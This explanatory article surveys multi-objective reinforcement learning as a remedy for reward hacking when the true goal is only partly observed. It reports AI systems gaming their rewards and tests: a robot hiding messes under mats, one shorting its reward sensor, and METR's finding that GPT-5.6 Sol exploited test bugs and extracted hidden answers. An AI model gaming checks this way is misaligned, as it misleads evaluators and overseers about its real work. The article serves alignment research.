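# Separate objectives for a true goal and its proxy: ordering-based and weighted-sum methods when the true goal is only partly observed

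## What does it mean to give an agent the true goal and a proxy as separate objectives?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Designers can rarely write a reward that captures everything they want, so they usually train the agent on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal. An agent that becomes very good at scoring well on the proxy may do badly at the true goal. One proposed remedy is to give the agent several explicit objectives, including the true goal, even if designers can measure the true goal only some of the time.

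### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates a range of hazards with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can earn the reward by disabling its vision or covering the messes with something it cannot see through.

Suppose the robot in the covering trick has a dirt sensor that gives it one point whenever a mess disappears from view, whether the robot mops up the spill or covers it with a mat. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands, where the messes are and how many mats it has left. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as mopping, laying a mat or moving on. Each action brings a reward and leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task, consists of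 the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards.

The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over an episode, here one cleaning shift. Where a task has no natural end, researchers usually discount later rewards:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that for tasks that do end, the return is typically the undiscounted sum of rewards. Chance makes the return vary from one episode to the next, so researchers compare policies by their *value function*, which gives the expected return from each starting state.

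Suppose a shift lasts ten minutes and there is always another mess in reach. Removing a mess takes two minutes, and covering it with a mat takes one. A robot that only removes messes clears five and earns five points from the sensor, while a robot that only covers them clears none and earns ten. Training on the sensor alone therefore pushes the robot towards covering messes.

### Where the proxy and the true goal come apart

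In this example, the true goal is a clean office, which can be written as a reward of one point for each mess the robot actually removes. The proxy is the sensor reading. Covering everything is proxy-optimal behaviour, meaning that it scores highest on the proxy regardless of its effect on the true goal.

This failure is usually called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition, in which two reward functions form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. In the paper's example, a household robot has three rooms to clean, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no hacking can occur, because every choice that scores strictly higher on the proxy is at least as good for the owner. If the owner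 rewards it only for cleaning the attic, hacking is possible, because a clean attic scores higher on the proxy than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, but the owner prefers the clean bedroom and kitchen.

The attic-and-bedroom result depends on a short list of policies, in which the robot either cleans a room or does not, so it doesn't show that a careful designer can always pick a better proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent may choose among all policies, including those that randomise, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. As they acknowledge, their definition is strict, because a pair counts as hackable if any harmful improvement on the proxy exists, even if training would never find it.

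*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving test, which compares the agent with a base policy such as typical human behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. If the base policy is a human cleaner who clears four messes in a shift, the robot with the mats fails this test too.

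The gap in current AI systems is large enough to spoil attempts to measure them. In a post of 26 June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

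In some attempts, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. METR counts both as cheating. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same test software.

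If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Discarding the doubtful attempts gives 71 hours, but the interval is very wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not describe any of these estimates as robust. It thought the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, so the highest estimate is hard to accept.

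Here, the proxy is a passed test and the true goal is a task solved within the rules. The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on which one METR counts. METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects, so it observes the true goal only partly. These tests were run on a finished model, so they provide no evidence on whether separate objectives in training would have made it cheat less.

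### From one number to several

A designer who knew about the mats could keep a single reward and subtract points for each mat on the floor. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe this as the common workflow. Engineers attach rewards and penalties to events, train the agent, watch it, and revise the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues regard the process as semi-blind, since engineers try only a few of the possible combinations and guess at the effect of each. Using a single reward also makes mistakes hard to diagnose. If a robot breaks a vase, an engineer can see only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 points lower. With separate numbers, the engineer could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%.

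Giving the agent separate objectives means keeping those numbers apart. A *vector reward* has one entry for each objective, so the sensor robot would receive a pair at every step, one entry for the true goal and one for the proxy. A *multi-objective Markov decision process* is the same model as before with a vector reward in place of the single number:

R : S × A × S → ℝᵈ, with d ≥ 2

The reward function R returns d numbers for each state, action and next state, so the return and the value function are also vectors. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) recommend vector rewards as a tool for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They say this may help produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

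There is a price. With one reward, any two policies have values that a designer can put in order, and for the standard discounted problem Roijers and colleagues cite a theorem that at least one optimal policy always exists. Vectors have no such natural order. What remains is *Pareto dominance*. Policy π dominates policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

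Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vⱼ(π) > Vⱼ(π′) for some objective j

The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto front*. For the cleaning robot, a few of the candidates look like this:

| Policy over one shift | True goal (messes removed) | Proxy (messes gone from view) | Does another policy dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | 5 | 5 | No |
| Remove three, cover four | 3 | 7 | No |
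| Cover everything | 0 | 10 | No |
| Remove three, then stand idle | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Stand idle throughout | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Dominance eliminates only the idle robots. The robot that covers everything stays on the Pareto front because no other policy matches its ten points on the proxy. So adding the true goal to the reward vector does not, by itself, rule out proxy-optimal behaviour. A policy that scores highest on the proxy is dominated only if another policy ties its proxy score and does better on the true goal.

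The Pareto front can also be very large. A robot that picks at random, before each shift, between removing everything and covering everything averages 2.5 on the true goal and 7.5 on the proxy, and no policy dominates that one either. Each change in the odds gives another undominated policy, so the front contains infinitely many. Hayes and colleagues note that this is often the case, especially when agents may randomise. According to *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the set can become prohibitively large to learn. Researchers still use the front because it always contains the best policy for any rule that rewards improvement on every objective, though someone has to supply that rule.

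Such rules fall into two families. Weighting methods multiply each objective by a fixed weight and add the results, so a large enough gain on the proxy can make up for a loss on the true goal. Ranking methods compare policies on the true goal first, and use the proxy only when policies tie on the true goal or reach a set level of it. For the robot, a weighted sum with 0.6 on the true goal and 0.4 on the proxy favours removing everything over covering everything, by 5 points to 4. With the weights swapped, covering wins by 6 to 5. A ranking with the true goal on top picks removal without any weights. However, this comparison makes ranking look better than it is, because it assumes that the robot knows its true-goal score.

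### The problem when the true goal is sometimes missing

The agent usually can't see the true-goal reward at every step. For example, a dirt sensor can report every second, but a supervisor who lifts the mats to check for dirt has other work to do. The agent therefore receives a proxy reward at every step, while each step also has a true-goal reward that the agent only sometimes sees. It must choose a policy from this incomplete record, and the designer judges the policy on its expected true-goal return over all steps, including those where the agent didn't see the true-goal reward.

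*Coverage* is the share of relevant events for which the agent sees the true-goal reward. Suppose the supervisor inspects one in five treated messes at random, so coverage is 20%. A robot that removes five messes sees, on average, one true-goal point. A robot that covers up ten sees about two zeros and eight blanks, along with ten points from the sensor. The designer still scores the first robot's shift at five and the second's at zero.

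Amodei and colleagues described a closely related problem, which they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but its performance depends on the reward from all of them. They suggested combining limited use of the true objective with frequent use of an imperfect proxy. In their version, the agent learns which readily available signals predict the true reward, and under what conditions. A separate-objectives design instead has the agent maximise the proxy in its own right, which needs justification. If the true-goal reward were always visible, a designer who cared only about the true goal could discard the proxy. The proxy is useful for guiding the agent when that reward is hidden, but that is also when proxy-optimal behaviour can go unpunished.

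A missing reward and a hidden state are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. A robot with a narrow camera may not know whether there is a spill in the next room. Researchers have long studied agents with such partial views, but Amodei and colleagues point out that most of this work still assumes the agent experiences its reward directly. The reverse can also happen. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) discusses robots whose training rewards are calculated using thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors. Outside the laboratory that equipment may be absent, so the robot receives no reward signal even though it sees its surroundings as well as before. In practice, one problem often causes the other. Because a cleaning robot cannot see the whole office, its designers tend to reward it for the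 messes it does see. Many proxies arise this way.

A missing reward also differs from a sparse one. In a sparse-reward task, the agent sees a reward value at every step, and it is nearly always zero. The agent learns from each zero that the step earned nothing, but when the reward is missing, it can't tell whether the step earned anything.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show the difference with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent at one end and a large coin at the far end. The agent collects a coin's reward whether or not it sees that reward, but it sees it only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin and leave the button alone. An agent that explores by assuming the best about anything it has not yet observed, a common and usually effective method, keeps returning to the small coin.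 It doesn't see the reward there, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. Parisi and colleagues then fill the empty cells with informative penalties that grow with distance from the large coin, so that rewards are no longer sparse. The agent still takes the small coin, because the shorter walk ends the penalties sooner. It can find out what the coins are worth only by pushing the button at least once, despite the button's penalty.

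## Why might a separate true-goal objective prevent proxy-optimal behaviour, and why might it not?

The argument for a separate true-goal objective has four premises. First, an agent that optimises only a proxy can nearly always raise the proxy at the true goal's expense. Second, adding the true goal to the agent's objectives removes the benefit of doing so. Third, keeping the true goal as a separate objective works better than combining it with the proxy into a single number. Fourth, and weakest, designers know what they want well enough to specify the true goal.

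### How much room a proxy leaves

Almost every proxy is hackable once the agent may choose among all policies, and the proof by Skalse and colleagues rests on the fact that expected return is linear. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy can expect to take action a in state s. The policy's expected return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. Each reward function therefore points in one direction in the space of these visit counts, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. An agent with a full range of policies can take that step.

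Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. Training therefore doesn't avoid the problem by producing only policies that score well on the proxy.

When the list of policies is finite, however, a non-trivial proxy that cannot be hacked always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to the original theorem. Such a proxy may still be hard to find, because whether a proxy can be hacked depends on the true values. Suppose the household robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives one point for each room cannot be hacked. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks a clean attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above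 a clean kitchen, so hacking becomes possible.

One objection is that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. The strict definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy with a low proxy score and a high true one. Skalse and colleagues remark that training may be very unlikely to find such a policy, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. The looser test, which uses a base policy for comparison, allows positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves under its own assumptions that a repaired reward is not hackable in that sense.

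The theorem also applies to one version of the remedy, a weighted sum of the true goal and the proxy. The sum is itself a single reward, so it is almost always hackable too. If the cleaning robot's reward puts a weight of 0.6 on messes removed and 0.4 on the sensor, removing three messes and standing idle scores 3, while covering everything scores 4. Switching to covering everything raises the sum but cuts the number of messes removed from three to zero. The best policy is still to remove everything, so the danger is that training stops before reaching it. A ranking that puts the true goal first rules out such a switch, because a policy with a lower true-goal return can never rank higher.

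### What happens to the parts of the goal left out

That advantage depends on the top objective being the whole true goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective covers only part of that goal.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. Utility is continuous and rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so the person cannot have unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world step by step, and its score on those attributes either reaches the maximum possible or grows without limit.

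If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This alone is not necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

The main theorem assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to have this effect. Under that assumption, the person's utility will end at or below any given level, however low, if the minimum value of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer includes, and for any continuous objective that increases with each of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the assumption the result fails for some incomplete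 objectives.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. With illustrative starting values, a floor of zero and an even shift of resources, the numbers develop like this:

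| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy raises true utility at first, which might persuade the designers that the proxy is good. Gaining the last 0.14 points on the proxy then lowers true utility by almost two points.

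If the designers add diversity as a third objective, an equally weighted sum pushes the three measured attributes to 5.77 each and well-being to zero. The total is 17.3, which is above 14.1 but below 20. A strict ranking of the same three objectives totals only 10, because whichever attribute comes first takes all the resources and the rest drop to zero. If the top objective is instead the sum of all four attributes, the ranking reaches the full 20. A ranking therefore protects the true goal best when its top objective is complete, but it can do more harm than a sum when the top objective covers only part of that goal.

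Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, in which case any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown. Alternatively, the person could keep changing the objective. At each stage, the person includes the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resources:

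sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is utility, C measures resource use and sᵢ is the level of attribute i. In the example, the sensitivity for each attribute equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the original objective is the right one. In the balanced state all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the person should stop the system. The guarantee requires a robot that wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot may waste resources, the safest plan in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

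### The dispute over a single reward

The argument so far does not require separate objectives. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) defend using a single numerical reward, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might need to learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

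Silver and colleagues treat the reward as a single number that can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover those cases too. Sutton put the view more bluntly after a 2015 talk on multi-objective reinforcement learning, telling the speakers that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to an Alignment Forum post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley.

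Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are more general, since a single reward is a vector with one entry. They add that a weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs, and that some rules, such as a lexicographic ordering, cannot be expressed as a single number. They also argue that although evolution selects for reproduction alone, it produces animals with separate drives for food, water, social contact and avoiding pain, and that the strength of each drive changes with circumstances. They concede that an artificial agent with one reward might likewise develop several internal ones, but they think it more practical to build them in.

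Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley begin their safety argument with the pebbles example, which reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that adding objectives for safety, law and ethics makes such behaviour less likely.

This is a fair criticism of the pebble reward, but it concerns what the reward leaves out. A designer could subtract points for harm and still use one number. With fixed weights w, it makes no difference to the agent's preferences whether the designer combines the rewards before or after adding them up:

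w · E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] = E[Σ γᵗ (w · rₜ)]

An agent that keeps a vector of rewards rₜ and weights their expected totals assigns each policy the same value as an agent that receives one weighted reward at each step. So if covering messes with mats is the best policy for one agent, it is also the best for the other.

Separation matters more when the rule isn't a weighted sum. Suppose the cleaning robot must remove at least four messes before its sensor score counts, and that it loses a true-goal point if it tips over a bin. It might reach four and then drop back to three, so nobody knows whether it has met the threshold until the shift ends. As Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out, a designer who insists on a single reward would have to track the separate totals outside the agent and reward it only at the end. An agent that receives the two rewards separately gets feedback throughout the shift.

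Separate objectives also help after training. If people's priorities change, an agent that has only seen the combined reward has to learn again from new rewards, while one that has learned about each objective can switch policies quickly. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a cycle in which the agent learns good policies for many possible priorities, runs one of them and reports on the trade-offs. An overseer then reviews the result and adjusts the priorities or adds an objective, much like the changing objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. This cycle makes proxy-optimal behaviour easier to correct, provided that someone notices it, but Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand. Learning about several objectives also generally takes more computation, and the algorithms are less mature.

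### The part of the goal that nobody measures

Splitting a reward into several entries adds no information about what the designer wants. For example, if no one measures community well-being, the designer cannot determine it by reordering or reweighting revenue, engagement and diversity.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this problem a mathematical form. A designer whose true reward is r\* sends the agent a message of k bits, from which the agent builds the reward r̂ that it maximises. The message might be a piece of code or a set of human judgements. Its length limits how much r̂ can reflect the true reward:

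k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

The right-hand side is the mutual information, the number of bits r̂ carries about r\*. Marklund and colleagues argue that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Splitting the same message among several rewards does not change k.

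The result concerns extremely capable agents. In the model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an agent whose capabilities the designer limits by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The result is therefore weak evidence about a cleaning robot. It still shows that separate objectives can help if the designer has information that a single number hides, such as the results of the supervisor's inspections under the mats, but can't make up for inspections that never take place.

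### Asking several designers

One way to get more information is to have several practitioners read the same task description and each write a reward for it. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley propose this in *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, a research funding application on Manifund. The agent would receive the rewards as a vector and combine them. The candidate rules are *maximin*, which picks the policy whose worst score on any of the rewards is highest, the mean, the median and measures of social welfare.

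Unlike in the cleaning robot example, every objective here is a proxy, and the true goal is represented only by what the proxies agree on. The researchers plan to test the agent in environments where they know the true reward but withhold it during training, and to compare it with agents trained on each practitioner's reward alone. Differences in scale are a known difficulty, since one practitioner's rewards in the tens could outweigh another's in the tenths.

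The motivation comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, each had an hour to design a reward function. The agent had 200 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it was supposed to spend as many of those steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

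Even so, 53% of them submitted rewards that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of the grid the best policy for their reward did worse than the best policy for the true one. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, in which a designer discards a reward that works better with some standard learning algorithm than the one submitted. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement, 15 had overfitted.

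The Manifund proposal assumes that people who work independently make independent errors, and it considers strong correlation between the errors very unlikely, given Booth and colleagues' analysis. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for software in a 1986 experiment. They collected 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification, and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than independence would predict. People who work separately will not make independent errors if the same parts of a problem are hard for all of them.

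Booth and colleagues' results also support this. The failures were concentrated in arrangements where food and water were far apart, and 83% of the experts designed their rewards by ranking how good each situation was in itself. Booth and colleagues identify this habit as the main cause of rewards that failed to encode the task, because an agent adds up rewards over time. One participant reasoned that being free of thirst was good and gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Another participant warned against rewarding the agent for that state, but then submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for it. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy for this reward also leaves the agent hungry.

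Small errors of this kind can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that starts in a common state with reward 0, must pass through an intermediate state with reward −1, and then reaches a goal with reward M before returning to the start. Suppose M is 20, and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. If a designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of +1, a full cycle earns 21 points in about 102 steps, or 0.2 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 a step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

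The value of extra designers depends heavily on how far they share such mistakes. Suppose three people write rewards, and the agent fails whenever at least two of them are flawed. At the 17% error rate for adjacent corners, independent errors would reduce the failure rate to about 8%, while perfectly shared errors would leave it at 17%. At the overall error rate of 53%, even independent errors would give a failure rate of about 55%, slightly worse than with one designer. This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because flawed rewards may err in different directions and partly cancel.

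Maximin needs less agreement among designers than the median does. If the rewards are on comparable scales, a single designer who penalises standing hungry at the water can make that policy's worst score low enough to rule it out. But one badly written reward can rule out a good policy in the same way. If every designer rewards standing at the water, neither maximin nor the median will reveal the error. The applicants also plan to try rewards written by language models, which would make extra specifications easy to produce, though several drafts from one model could easily repeat the same mistake.

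## In what ways can the true goal be only partly observed?

The cleaning robot's supervisor can leave different kinds of gaps in the true-goal reward, and a remedy for one kind can fail badly on another. She might inspect only the rooms near her desk, or come only when the robot calls her. She might inspect one in five treated messes, chosen at random. She might inspect every mess but mistake a mat for clean floor, or judge the whole shift from a photo of the doorway. She might also give no scores and only show the robot how she cleans.

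### Rewards visible only in some places or after some actions

The standard model for a reward whose visibility depends on the agent's behaviour is the *monitored Markov decision process*, which joins two processes. The *environment* is an ordinary task with states, actions and rewards. The *monitor* controls whether the agent sees the environment's reward, and has states, actions and rewards of its own. At every step the agent chooses one action for each process. For the cleaning robot, calling the supervisor is a monitor action, her location is a monitor state, and interrupting her gives a negative monitor reward. The robot's movements also affect the monitor, for example when the robot drives out of her sight.

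In place of the environment reward rᴱ, the agent receives r̂ᴱ, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent always sees the monitor reward rᴹ. Its aim is to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ)]

Rewards hidden behind ⊥ still count towards this sum.

In the corridor with two coins, the button switches on the monitor, and the agent then loses one point per step. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and lies one step to the left, the large coin is worth 1 and lies five steps to the right, and γ is 0.9. The small coin's true value to the agent is 0.1, and the large coin's is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An optimistic agent that assumes both coins are worth 1 values going left at 1 and going right at 0.66, and it values no plan that includes the button above zero. Seeing ⊥ on the left doesn't change these values, but if the agent had seen the 0.1, it would have gone right on its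 next attempt.

Another common way to explore is to pick a plausible version of the world at random and do what would be best in it. Parisi and colleagues point out that this can fail for the same reason, because pushing the button may not be the best action in any plausible version.

Some problems have no solution however well the agent explores. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, classify problems by the reward functions that the agent could never tell apart from the true one. A problem is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal for all of those functions, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, as happens when the agent never sees any reward. For example, the robot may have no way to learn whether covering messes in the basement is acceptable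 if the supervisor never goes there, and the problem is hopeless if she never inspects anything.

For small problems, a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any combination of state and action to any other, every environment reward must be visible under some state of the monitor, and the monitor must be truthful, showing either the true reward or ⊥. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider the second condition too strict for real tasks because, for example, a human supervisor may never be available in the evening.

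### Algorithms that seek out hidden rewards

The 2024 algorithm by Parisi and colleagues separates exploring from earning reward. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and finds the least-tried pair. It then computes

β = log t / N

where t is the number of steps so far and N is the count for that pair. If β exceeds a set threshold, the agent heads for the pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Since log t grows slowly, the share of time that the agent spends exploring shrinks towards zero, though it never gives up on any action completely.

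A separate policy steers the agent towards the chosen pair. It learns from a signal that is 1 when the agent reaches the pair and 0 otherwise, and the agent can always see this signal. The agent will therefore push the button eventually, however much reward it expects to lose by doing so. Whenever it does see a reward, it updates a reward model, which it uses to estimate the rewards it doesn't see.

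Parisi and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds with several monitors. In one, the agent could see its current reward by accepting a penalty of 0.2. In another, it could ask one of several experts, only one of whom was available at a time. The hardest required a sequence of penalized monitor actions in the right order. Over 100 runs, the algorithm was the only one of the six tested to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs with every monitor. Optimistic exploration was the best method in predictable worlds with fully visible rewards, but it failed when rewards could be hidden.

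Unlike the 2024 algorithm, the one by Kazemipour and colleagues does not assume that the agent can eventually see every reward. It builds a model of the environment and the monitor, and adds an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the agent gathers data. If the agent has never seen the reward for an action in some state, the algorithm uses the lowest reward possible in the task. The resulting policy is *minimax-optimal*, meaning it is the best policy if every reward that can never be seen is as low as possible.

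Such pessimism could stop the agent from ever looking. The algorithm therefore reserves some episodes for observation, in which it favours actions whose rewards might still become visible. After n failed attempts to see a reward, its upper estimate of the chance of seeing it is

1 − e^(−c/n)

where c is a constant that sets the level of confidence. With c = 3, the estimate is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying.

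Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first bound on how long learning takes. With high probability, the policy is within ε of minimax-optimal at all but roughly

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. Reducing that chance from 20% to 5% makes the bound four times as large. They show in a simpler setting that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

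The newer algorithm significantly outperformed the 2024 one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and did about equally well on the other five. In a separate test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest while avoiding squares with a reward of −10 that it could never see. Unlike the 2024 algorithm, which kept visiting these squares, the newer one learned to avoid them, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5% of the time. It needed 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

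This test favours pessimism because the hidden squares carried the worst possible reward. A pessimistic agent would still have avoided them if they had carried a high reward. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the 2024 algorithm converges in unsolvable problems if its initial reward estimates are pessimistic, so much of the difference on hidden squares comes from the starting assumption.

Both algorithms rely on counting visits, which is impractical in large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied a plant-watering robot in a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it could give up 0.2 points to see its reward. A table would have needed more than 10¹⁸ states, so the robot used neural networks to estimate rewards and values.

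Over 10 runs, the robot with a learned reward model performed best and soon stopped taking a penalty to see its rewards. A version that treated each unseen reward as zero took the penalty at every step, while one that discarded unseen rewards took it only when watering. Both kept taking the penalty even though they would have earned the same rewards without seeing them.

A neural network can also estimate rewards where the agent never sees any. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that this gave near-optimal behaviour in some formally unsolvable problems, presumably because unmonitored plants look like monitored ones. The network can also predict rewards that are not there. To make the agent more cautious, the researchers sample N possible reward models and improve the policy against the average of the k worst.

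### A random sample of events

Random inspection is the mildest of these gaps, because the rewards the agent sees are representative of the rest. If the supervisor checks one treated mess in five at random, the share of inspected messes that the robot really removed will match, on average, the share for all messes. The main drawback is that learning takes longer, since the robot must treat five times as many messes to get an equally precise estimate. The inspected messes are no longer representative if her choice depends on what she would find. If she lifts only the mats nearest the door, the robot learns nothing about the mats at the back.

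Hiding rewards at random can still mislead an agent that explores badly. One of the monitors that Parisi and colleagues tested hid each positive or negative reward with a probability of 50%. Agents that explored optimistically then settled on inferior policies, because their early reward estimates were wrong and led them away from the observations that would have corrected them. The test was slightly easier than random inspection of an office because zero rewards were always visible, so a blank implied that the reward was positive or negative.

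### Rewards reported with errors

The cases so far assume that any reward the agent sees is correct. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study what happens when it may be wrong. Random errors average out over many observations, but systematic ones do not. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot gets the same false reading each time it returns to the shower.

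In their model, every state s has a true reward and a corruption function Cₛ, and the agent sees only

observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an optimal agent that knows which world it is in. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. To prove this, they pair each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption makes both worlds look identical. Any policy behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to one point per step, so a policy that does well in one must do badly in the other.

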